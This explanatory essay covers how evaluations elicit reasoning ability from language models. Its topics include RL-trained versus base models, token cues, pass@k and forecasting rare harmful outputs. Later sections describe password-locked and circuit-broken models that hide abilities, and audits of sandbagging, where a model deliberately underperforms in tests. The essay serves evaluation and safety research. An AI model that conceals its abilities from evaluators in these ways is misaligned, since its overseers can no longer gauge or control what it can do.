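Training may have improved the ability while bad openings under the unfamiliar prompt hid the improvement. Results from the larger Olmo-3-32B provide a check. Under a prompt not used in its training, the trained model scored 54.3%, and adding a cue raised this to 92.4%. But the base model already scored 91.5% with a similar cue, so training added less than a point once both models had a good opening.

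### Borrowing a few tokens

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* found that later tokens played a larger role. Its main experiment used Qwen3-4B and the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 responses per problem and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Training raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model nearly always started with "Alright, I have this problem" and wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model.

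To find out which of the changes mattered, the researchers ran both models side by side on the same text. They let the base model sample as usual unless the two models had different most probable next tokens, in which case they used the trained model's token. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens.

| Method | One response | Any of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
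| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, with the base model's top token wherever the two differ | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| The trained model's token wherever the two differ | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The borrowed tokens recovered about 90% of the gain in single-response accuracy. "Alright" alone recovered 35%, and the later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 points. Using the base model's own top token at the same places, which also replaces random draws with a definite choice, added only 1.5 points.

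Four per cent still amounts to about 250 decisions in each response, and each one affects everything the base model writes afterwards. Responses with borrowed tokens averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248.

One problem asks for the number of pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation factorises into two simpler ones with 67 and 51 solutions, and (0, 0) satisfies both, so the answer is 117. The base model can find the two families, but it never checked whether they overlap, and all 16 of its responses were wrong. In one response with tokens borrowed from the trained model, the total had reached 118. The base model's top token would have started a new section, but the trained model's token was "Wait". The response then turned to whether the two cases overlap. The base model wrote most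 of the check that followed, so it evidently could do the check but didn't start it.

A justified doubt doesn't always correct the reasoning. On one geometry problem, a borrowed "Wait" led to a valid question about whether the diagonals of a rhombus must lie along the axes, but the response kept that assumption and got the wrong answer.

Adding "Wait" by rule made the base model much less accurate. Forcing the word wherever the model started a new section after a formula reduced accuracy to 4.5%. Inserting it whenever it was among the five most probable tokens gave 6.3%, and every response with six or more insertions was wrong. Forcing it after an "Alright" opening reduced accuracy to 0.3%. The trained model uses "Wait" just as often and benefits from it, so the benefit must depend on where the word appears and what else has changed.

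A small classifier that used mainly the base model's own uncertainty could find the positions where training had changed the predictions most. Given one such position and one ordinary position, it ranked them correctly about 97% of the time. Resampling at those positions still didn't improve accuracy, so the base model's uncertainty shows where a decision matters but not which choice is right.

### Coverage with 256 attempts

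The same paper measured pass@k with hundreds of responses per problem, in a separate run.

| Qwen3-4B, 120 AIME problems | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 128 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |

The base model caught up with the trained one at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But the borrowed-token method, which mixes the two models, beat the trained model by 6.1 points (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0). Mixing whole responses didn't have this effect. Taking 92% of the responses from the trained model and the rest from the base model matched the borrowed-token method at k = 1 but solved only 61.5% of the problems at k = 256. Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern, with 68.3% for the base model, 66.8%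 for the trained model and 72.5% with borrowed tokens.

The trained model's narrow coverage seems to come at least partly from its lack of variety, and its own pass@256 understates how good its choices are. Sixteen of its responses to a problem had about three distinct openings on average, compared with nearly ten for the borrowed-token method. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature to restore variety, which helped slightly but didn't close the gap with the base model.

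These figures don't show that training created solutions the base model could never write. The borrowed-token method leads the base model by 5.9 points, but the interval for that lead includes zero. Nobody checked the reasoning in the responses, and random guessing would solve 23% of AIME problems in 256 attempts. The base model's curve is still rising steeply between 128 and 256 attempts, as it would if guesses accounted for some of the late successes. The comparison also gives each method the same number of attempts and doesn't account for the extra compute needed to run two models at once.

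### All of the gain or a third of it

A fixed opening recovered all of the gain on MATH-500 for Olmo-3-7B but only 35% of it on AIME for Qwen3-4B. The difficulty of the tests may explain the difference. A good start may be enough for a problem that the model can nearly always solve once it reasons, while a harder problem requires many good decisions. Wang and colleagues' figures for Olmo-3-7B fit this explanation. On AIME 2024, the model scored 23.3% with the fixed opening, while the trained version released by the Allen Institute for AI scored 35.2%, so the opening recovered only about half of the gain.

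Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though. On the same AIME problems, Qwen3-14B scored 30.0% with its cue and 26.6% after training, and Olmo-3-32B scored about 42% either way. Wang and colleagues trained these two models for only 300 steps, on MATH problems and with responses of at most 4,096 tokens. Qwen3-4B was trained for 460 steps on a different set of about 17,000 problems. A short run on easier problems may do little more than fix the opening of a response, in which case a cue can easily match it. This is a guess, since neither team varied only the amount of training.

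The choice of cue also matters. "Alright" was the trained Qwen3-4B's habitual opening, and no one had searched for the best opening for the base model before using it. Wang and colleagues did search, and they selected openings that start with "To". "Alright" doesn't appear to be among the 20 likely openings they list for the base model under either prompt. In their training run, the probability of starting with "To" rose from 0.20 to 0.58. On MATH-500, starting with "To determine" raised the base model's accuracy from 54.9% to 71.5%, about four fifths of the way to the trained model's 75.4%.

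In the AIME experiment, the base model's most probable first token was already "To" in about half of the responses that began with a borrowed "Alright". The baseline may therefore have included much of the benefit of a good opening. With a different prompt and no cue, Wang and colleagues' Qwen3-4B scored only 2.4% on AIME 2024 and 1.5% on AIME 2025. Starting with "To" raised both scores to about 10%, which was the baseline in the other experiment.

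Wang and colleagues also used a higher token limit, 31,744 compared with 8,192 in the AIME experiment. If an opening makes the base model reason for longer, the lower limit could cut off some solutions before they reach the answer.

The two papers' findings about individual tokens are easier to reconcile. Wang and colleagues averaged the differences between the models at each position, and an average can be small even if the models differ sharply at a few positions that vary from response to response. If they differ at a few per cent of positions, a long response can still contain hundreds of differences.

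### Learning when to reason

If training mainly promotes behaviour that the model already has, it might not need accurate rewards. According to Wang and colleagues, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) found that even random rewards can improve reasoning in some models by promoting behaviour that pretraining had already made likely. Random rewards carry no information about which solutions are correct, so they can't teach a model any mathematics. But the effect doesn't occur in all models, and accurate rewards may still improve reasoning further.

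Venhoff and colleagues argue for a more specific version of this view in a 2025 paper, *Base models know how to reason, thinking models learn when*. They studied the models' internal computations and concluded that training teaches a model when to use reasoning steps that the base model already has. The overlap problem fits this conclusion, since the base model could carry out the check once something prompted it. The failure of the forced "Wait" also fits, because a rule that inserts the word at fixed places gets the timing wrong.

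The borrowed tokens suggest that timing may be only part of the explanation. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* examined 38 correct responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Pauses such as "Wait", openings such as "Alright" and the prefix "Re" made up less than 3% of the replacements. About three quarters were ordinary words, and another 2% were numbers, which sometimes corrected a value that broke one of the problem's conditions. Many of the ordinary words probably only changed the phrasing, but the paper didn't test which ones affected the answer. It proposes keeping only the trained model's reflective words, where that model would put them, and comparing this with a rule that inserts them equally often. If those few words recovered most of the gain, the case for timing would be much stronger.

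## What capability tests can miss

A model's test score depends on the prompt, the decoding rule, the number of attempts and the length limit, so it makes little sense to ask for its one real score. Changing any of these can change the score a lot. Mistral-7B's GSM8K scores, for example, range from 5% to 52% without retraining, and whether Qwen3-4B looks better after reinforcement learning depends on how many attempts it gets.

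A low score is weak evidence that a model can't do something. A model that solves 42% of the problems under one set-up can solve at least that many, leaving aside luck and memorised answers, but it might solve many more under another. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, point out that it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because an untried prompt might bring it out. A failure is stronger evidence when the attempts to elicit the ability were better.

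### Three questions a test can answer

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model *exhibits* an ability if it responds well to typical inputs for a task, and *possesses* the ability if some reasonable prompt gets it to respond well. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, it can ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary.

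This definition leaves out abilities that appear only after further training, which matter when other people can change the model's weights. So there are three questions that a test might answer:

- What does the model usually do? The evaluator uses an ordinary prompt, default settings and one attempt. Anyone planning to rely on the model needs this figure.
- What can it do with cheap elicitation? The evaluator can rewrite the prompt, supply the first few words, change the decoding or take many attempts, but leaves the weights alone. This is roughly what a determined user could get.
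- What could it do after light training? The evaluator fine-tunes the model on a small number of examples. This matters if the developer releases the weights or someone steals them.

Olmo-3-7B solves 42% of MATH-500 problems by default, but it can solve at least 78%, its score with a two-token cue.

### One success in a hundred

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. A test with one attempt per problem will almost always record a failure. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and with 300 it is about 95%.

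The user has 100 responses, of which about one is right. If the task is to write a program and the user has good tests for it, one right response is enough, because the user can run the tests to find it. If the user has no way to tell which response is right, one picked at random will be right about 1% of the time, however many responses there are. A majority vote will probably do even worse, because some wrong answer is likely to be more common than the right one.

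Most real checkers fall somewhere in between. Suppose a checker accepts every correct solution but also accepts a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones. If the model is right with probability $p$, the chance that an accepted solution is right is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}.$$

With $p$ = 1%, if a checker accepts 5% of bad solutions, only 17% of the solutions it accepts will be right. If it accepts 1% of bad solutions, the figure is 50%, and at 0.1% it is 91%. Taking more attempts produces more accepted solutions, but the same share of them will be right.

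When the user can check the work also matters. Suppose a task has three steps, each with a 1% chance of success. A user who can check each step before going on will need about 300 single-step attempts. If the user can check only the final result, all three steps have to succeed in the same run, which happens about once in a million runs.

Pass@k corresponds to a user who can check answers perfectly, because the evaluator has the answer key. This is close to true for programming and for many hacking tasks, where the attacker can see whether the attack worked, but far from true for medical advice or a research plan. The user must also be able to fail without serious consequences. A program that fails its tests wastes a little computing time, whereas a failed attack on a real network may alert its defenders.

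The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) provides some evidence of this difference between tasks. The Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents increasingly large token budgets. Performance kept rising on coding, maths and security tasks, where an agent can often check its own work by running code or testing an exploit. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget.

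### Outputs too rare to appear in a test

Some rare outputs matter even if nobody is trying to produce them. If a model has a one in 100,000 chance of giving a harmful response to each request, it will do so repeatedly over millions of requests, but a test of 1,000 requests will miss it 99% of the time. Even a model with a rate of 0.3% would pass that test about one time in twenty, so a clean result doesn't rule out a rate that high.

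Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such outputs from tests that are too small to contain any. The work came mostly from Anthropic. The method relies on the fact that a request can fail every time anyone tries it and still have a measurable chance of succeeding:

1. For each test request, estimate the elicitation probability $p$, which is the chance that a sampled response to it shows the behaviour.
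2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\log(1/n) = a\psi_n + b$, where $\psi_n$ is the score that one request in $n$ exceeds.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in real use.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, is the reason to expect a straight line. Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The line implies that every tenfold increase in requests shrinks the exponent by a third. The forecast probability is therefore about 0.2% for the worst request in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the worst in 100,000, even though the original test would have produced no harmful responses.

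Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and the base models behind them. Their forecasts of the worst of 90,000 requests, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been far off. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the top ten, was too low 72% of the time.

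They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single request is dangerous, because small probabilities add up over many requests. But the forecasts assume that future requests resemble the test requests, and people who want to misuse a model will change their requests when the first ones fail.

A similar method for problem solving would be useful, because an evaluator could estimate a success rate of one in a million without taking a million samples. But the existing method doesn't transfer directly. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues compute $p$ as the model's probability of producing one specific harmful text. This takes little compute but, as they note, it misses every other wording, and a worked solution can be worded in many ways.

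A smaller test sampled at least 100 responses to each request and correctly predicted 75% of the time when the worst request would succeed more than half the time. But the method was supposed to avoid the work of sampling so many responses. The UK AI Security Institute still lists predicting high-budget performance from lower-budget runs as an open question.

### Hiding an ability on purpose

When an evaluator fails to elicit an ability, the model may lack it or the method may have missed it. Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether elicitation methods could recover an ability they had deliberately hidden. They trained models to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't, then tried to recover the strong answers without the password. The score with the password shows how much there is to recover.

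In the coding task, a 7-billion-parameter Deepseek model learned to imitate the poor programs of the much smaller Pythia-1B unless the prompt contained the password. The other tasks were competition maths, explaining what is wrong with code, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. All the scores come from greedy decoding.

On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. One worked solution can't contain much mathematics, so the training must have brought out ability the model already had. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer contains little information and is easy to memorise.

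The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When they came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama-7B but often remained far below its own performance with the password, no matter how many demonstrations were used. This is a problem for an evaluator who suspects that a model is better than any expert available to write the demonstrations.

Greenblatt and colleagues used reinforcement learning when they had no demonstrations. In one version, the model went through 50 rounds, each time answering 640 problems and training on 64 of its best answers. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and code criticism. It did much worse on maths when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at maths that there were hardly any correct answers to reinforce. GRPO also needs some correct answers to reinforce. Base models that skip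 their reasoning are a much easier case, because many already produce correct solutions in a fair share of samples.

An ability that researchers have deliberately locked may be unusually easy to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained the models to be good at each task, so the strong behaviour was probably more prominent in them than a naturally hidden ability would be. To check one part of this worry, they trained tiny models from scratch on a simple task and the lock at the same time. These models could still be unlocked, but doing so took two to four times as many examples as it did for models that had acquired the lock later.

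Greenblatt and colleagues wrote in 2024 that only a few natural cases of failed elicitation were known. The token cues in Olmo and Qwen3, which behave a lot like passwords that nobody chose, are now good examples.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, made the hidden ability harder to recover. They built both ordinary password-locked models and models that used circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal states when the password is missing. Prompting could still recover the ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task only fine-tuning could recover it from the circuit-broken model.

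Fine-tuning is still the most widely adopted method, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which includes prefilling the response among its standard comparison methods. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports equally good results from a method that uses about 40 pairs of recordings of the model's internal states, with the ability showing in one recording of each pair and hidden in the other. Making those recordings for a password-locked model requires the password, so an evaluator who only suspected a hidden ability probably could not use this method.

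*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) found that prompting was unreliable at recovering abilities that models had learned to conceal in tests, while training on one correct demonstration of the test task always recovered them. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't concealing anything, so a higher score after training is not reliable evidence of concealment, but it is still useful to an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do.

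Taylor and colleagues couldn't elicit an ability by training the model on a different task. Greenblatt and colleagues had similarly found that demonstrations from a subject that had never been locked did little, although demonstrations from one locked subject unlocked the others, even when each had its own password. So if an evaluator trains a model on correct examples of a task and still can't elicit the ability, that is fairly good evidence that the model lacks it. Without training on that same task, the failure is much weaker evidence.

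There are exceptions even then, some of them fairly mundane. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* mentions that a model might do better with a strategy no human would use than by imitating human demonstrations, or that it might need more examples than the evaluator has.

### What evaluators do now

The European Union's general-purpose AI Code of Practice sets out what developers should do about elicitation. The Code is optional. As the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against them since August 2026.

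Developers who sign the Code promise to use elicitation that is at least state-of-the-art when they evaluate models for systemic risks. Examples in the text on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act site include prompt engineering, fine-tuning, tools and changes to how much computation a model can use. The elicitation has to be at least as good as what likely misusers could do themselves. It also has to match how people are expected to use the model, for example by giving it the same tools.

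Under the Code, evaluators should also get enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Where appropriate, they should have access to the model's raw output scores and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The raw scores would be enough to run CoT-decoding, though the Code doesn't mention that method.

METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, published guidelines in which the evaluator first gives the model basic fine-tuning, tools and room for a chain of thought, then sorts the remaining failures into three kinds. A *spurious* failure has an easy fix that works on nearly any task, such as when an agent submits its answer without checking it despite having plenty of tokens left. The evaluator can fix such failures even during the final test, or count the run as a success. A *real* failure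 has no obvious fix, and counts against the model if it persists after a serious effort to fix it on practice tasks. *Tradeoffs* fall in between, because a fix for one kind of task may do harm on another.

A base model that immediately answers with a number looks like a clear case of spurious failure. The cues are harder to classify. Qwen3-14B's cue improved its maths but made its programming slightly worse, which is a tradeoff in METR's terms. METR describes its categories as reasoned guesses that it had not tested experimentally. It suggests trying the whole procedure on a password-locked model, and warns that occasional successes on very hard tasks may be lucky guesses.

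The UK AI Security Institute uses a checklist for its elicitation experiments. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which it published in July 2025, includes techniques such as generating several responses and choosing the best. The Institute also reports how many attempts succeed. In May 2026, it announced that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated cyberattack that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. At that success rate, a test with only one attempt would miss the ability 70% of the time.

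The Institute's work on token budgets shows how much a limit on length can make a test understate a model's capability. About 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks required a budget of at least 10 million tokens. No model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, until the budget reached at least 30 million. The Institute also estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased this estimate from about 2 hours to 14.

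These tests differ from pass@k because an agent can spend a large budget on one long attempt in which it corrects its own mistakes. In both kinds of test, though, a score that is still rising when the budget runs out is a lower bound. The Institute recommends reporting the whole curve of score against budget.

AI developers describe some of their practices in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares several developers' practices with the Code, and records flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and pass@5 results in some tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tested whether a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse, could run a political influence campaign. This version was well below the level needed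 to do so unaided. The fully trained model refused, so testing it alone would have revealed little about its ability.

OpenAI instead counts some refusals as successes to get a conservative upper bound, according to a passage from the model's system card quoted in the LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*. The post argues that a few apparent jumps in ability probably result from this adjustment. The figure is an upper bound only with respect to refusals, because it doesn't account for problems that the model tried and failed but could have solved with a better prompt or more attempts. Wang and colleagues also found that a base model is more or less likely to refuse depending on how its response starts.

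The techniques listed in the Code, METR's guidelines and the Institute's protocol don't include testing the base model or changing how the first token is chosen. This makes sense for agents, because an untuned base model is bad at following instructions and using tools. Base models are more common in research, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

### How much is left to find

Evaluators arguably lose little by leaving these methods out. Developers mostly test models that have had extensive post-training, and those models usually write out their reasoning without help. Even for the older PaLM-2 Large, asking for step-by-step reasoning worked better on GSM8K than Wang and Zhou's method with ten branches. Fine-tuning the model on good demonstrations, as METR recommends, should also remove a tendency to answer too quickly.

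This is mostly right for finished products. It is less safe for base models that developers release openly or checkpoints they test during training. The usual test for those is a prompt with a few worked examples, which can badly understate their ability, as it did for Olmo-3-32B. A finished model may also have lost some of the base model's coverage during reinforcement learning, so developers who want to know the most a model can do have some reason to test the base version too.

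The other objection is that counting any success in hundreds of attempts exaggerates what a model can do. A person who gets one answer right in 256 tries, and can't tell which one, doesn't know how to solve the problem. This objection seems correct for tasks without a good checker, where pass@256 is a poor measure of usefulness. It doesn't apply to CoT-decoding or token cues, which produce one final answer without using the answer key. When these methods raise a score by 30 points, users can get the full gain by applying them.
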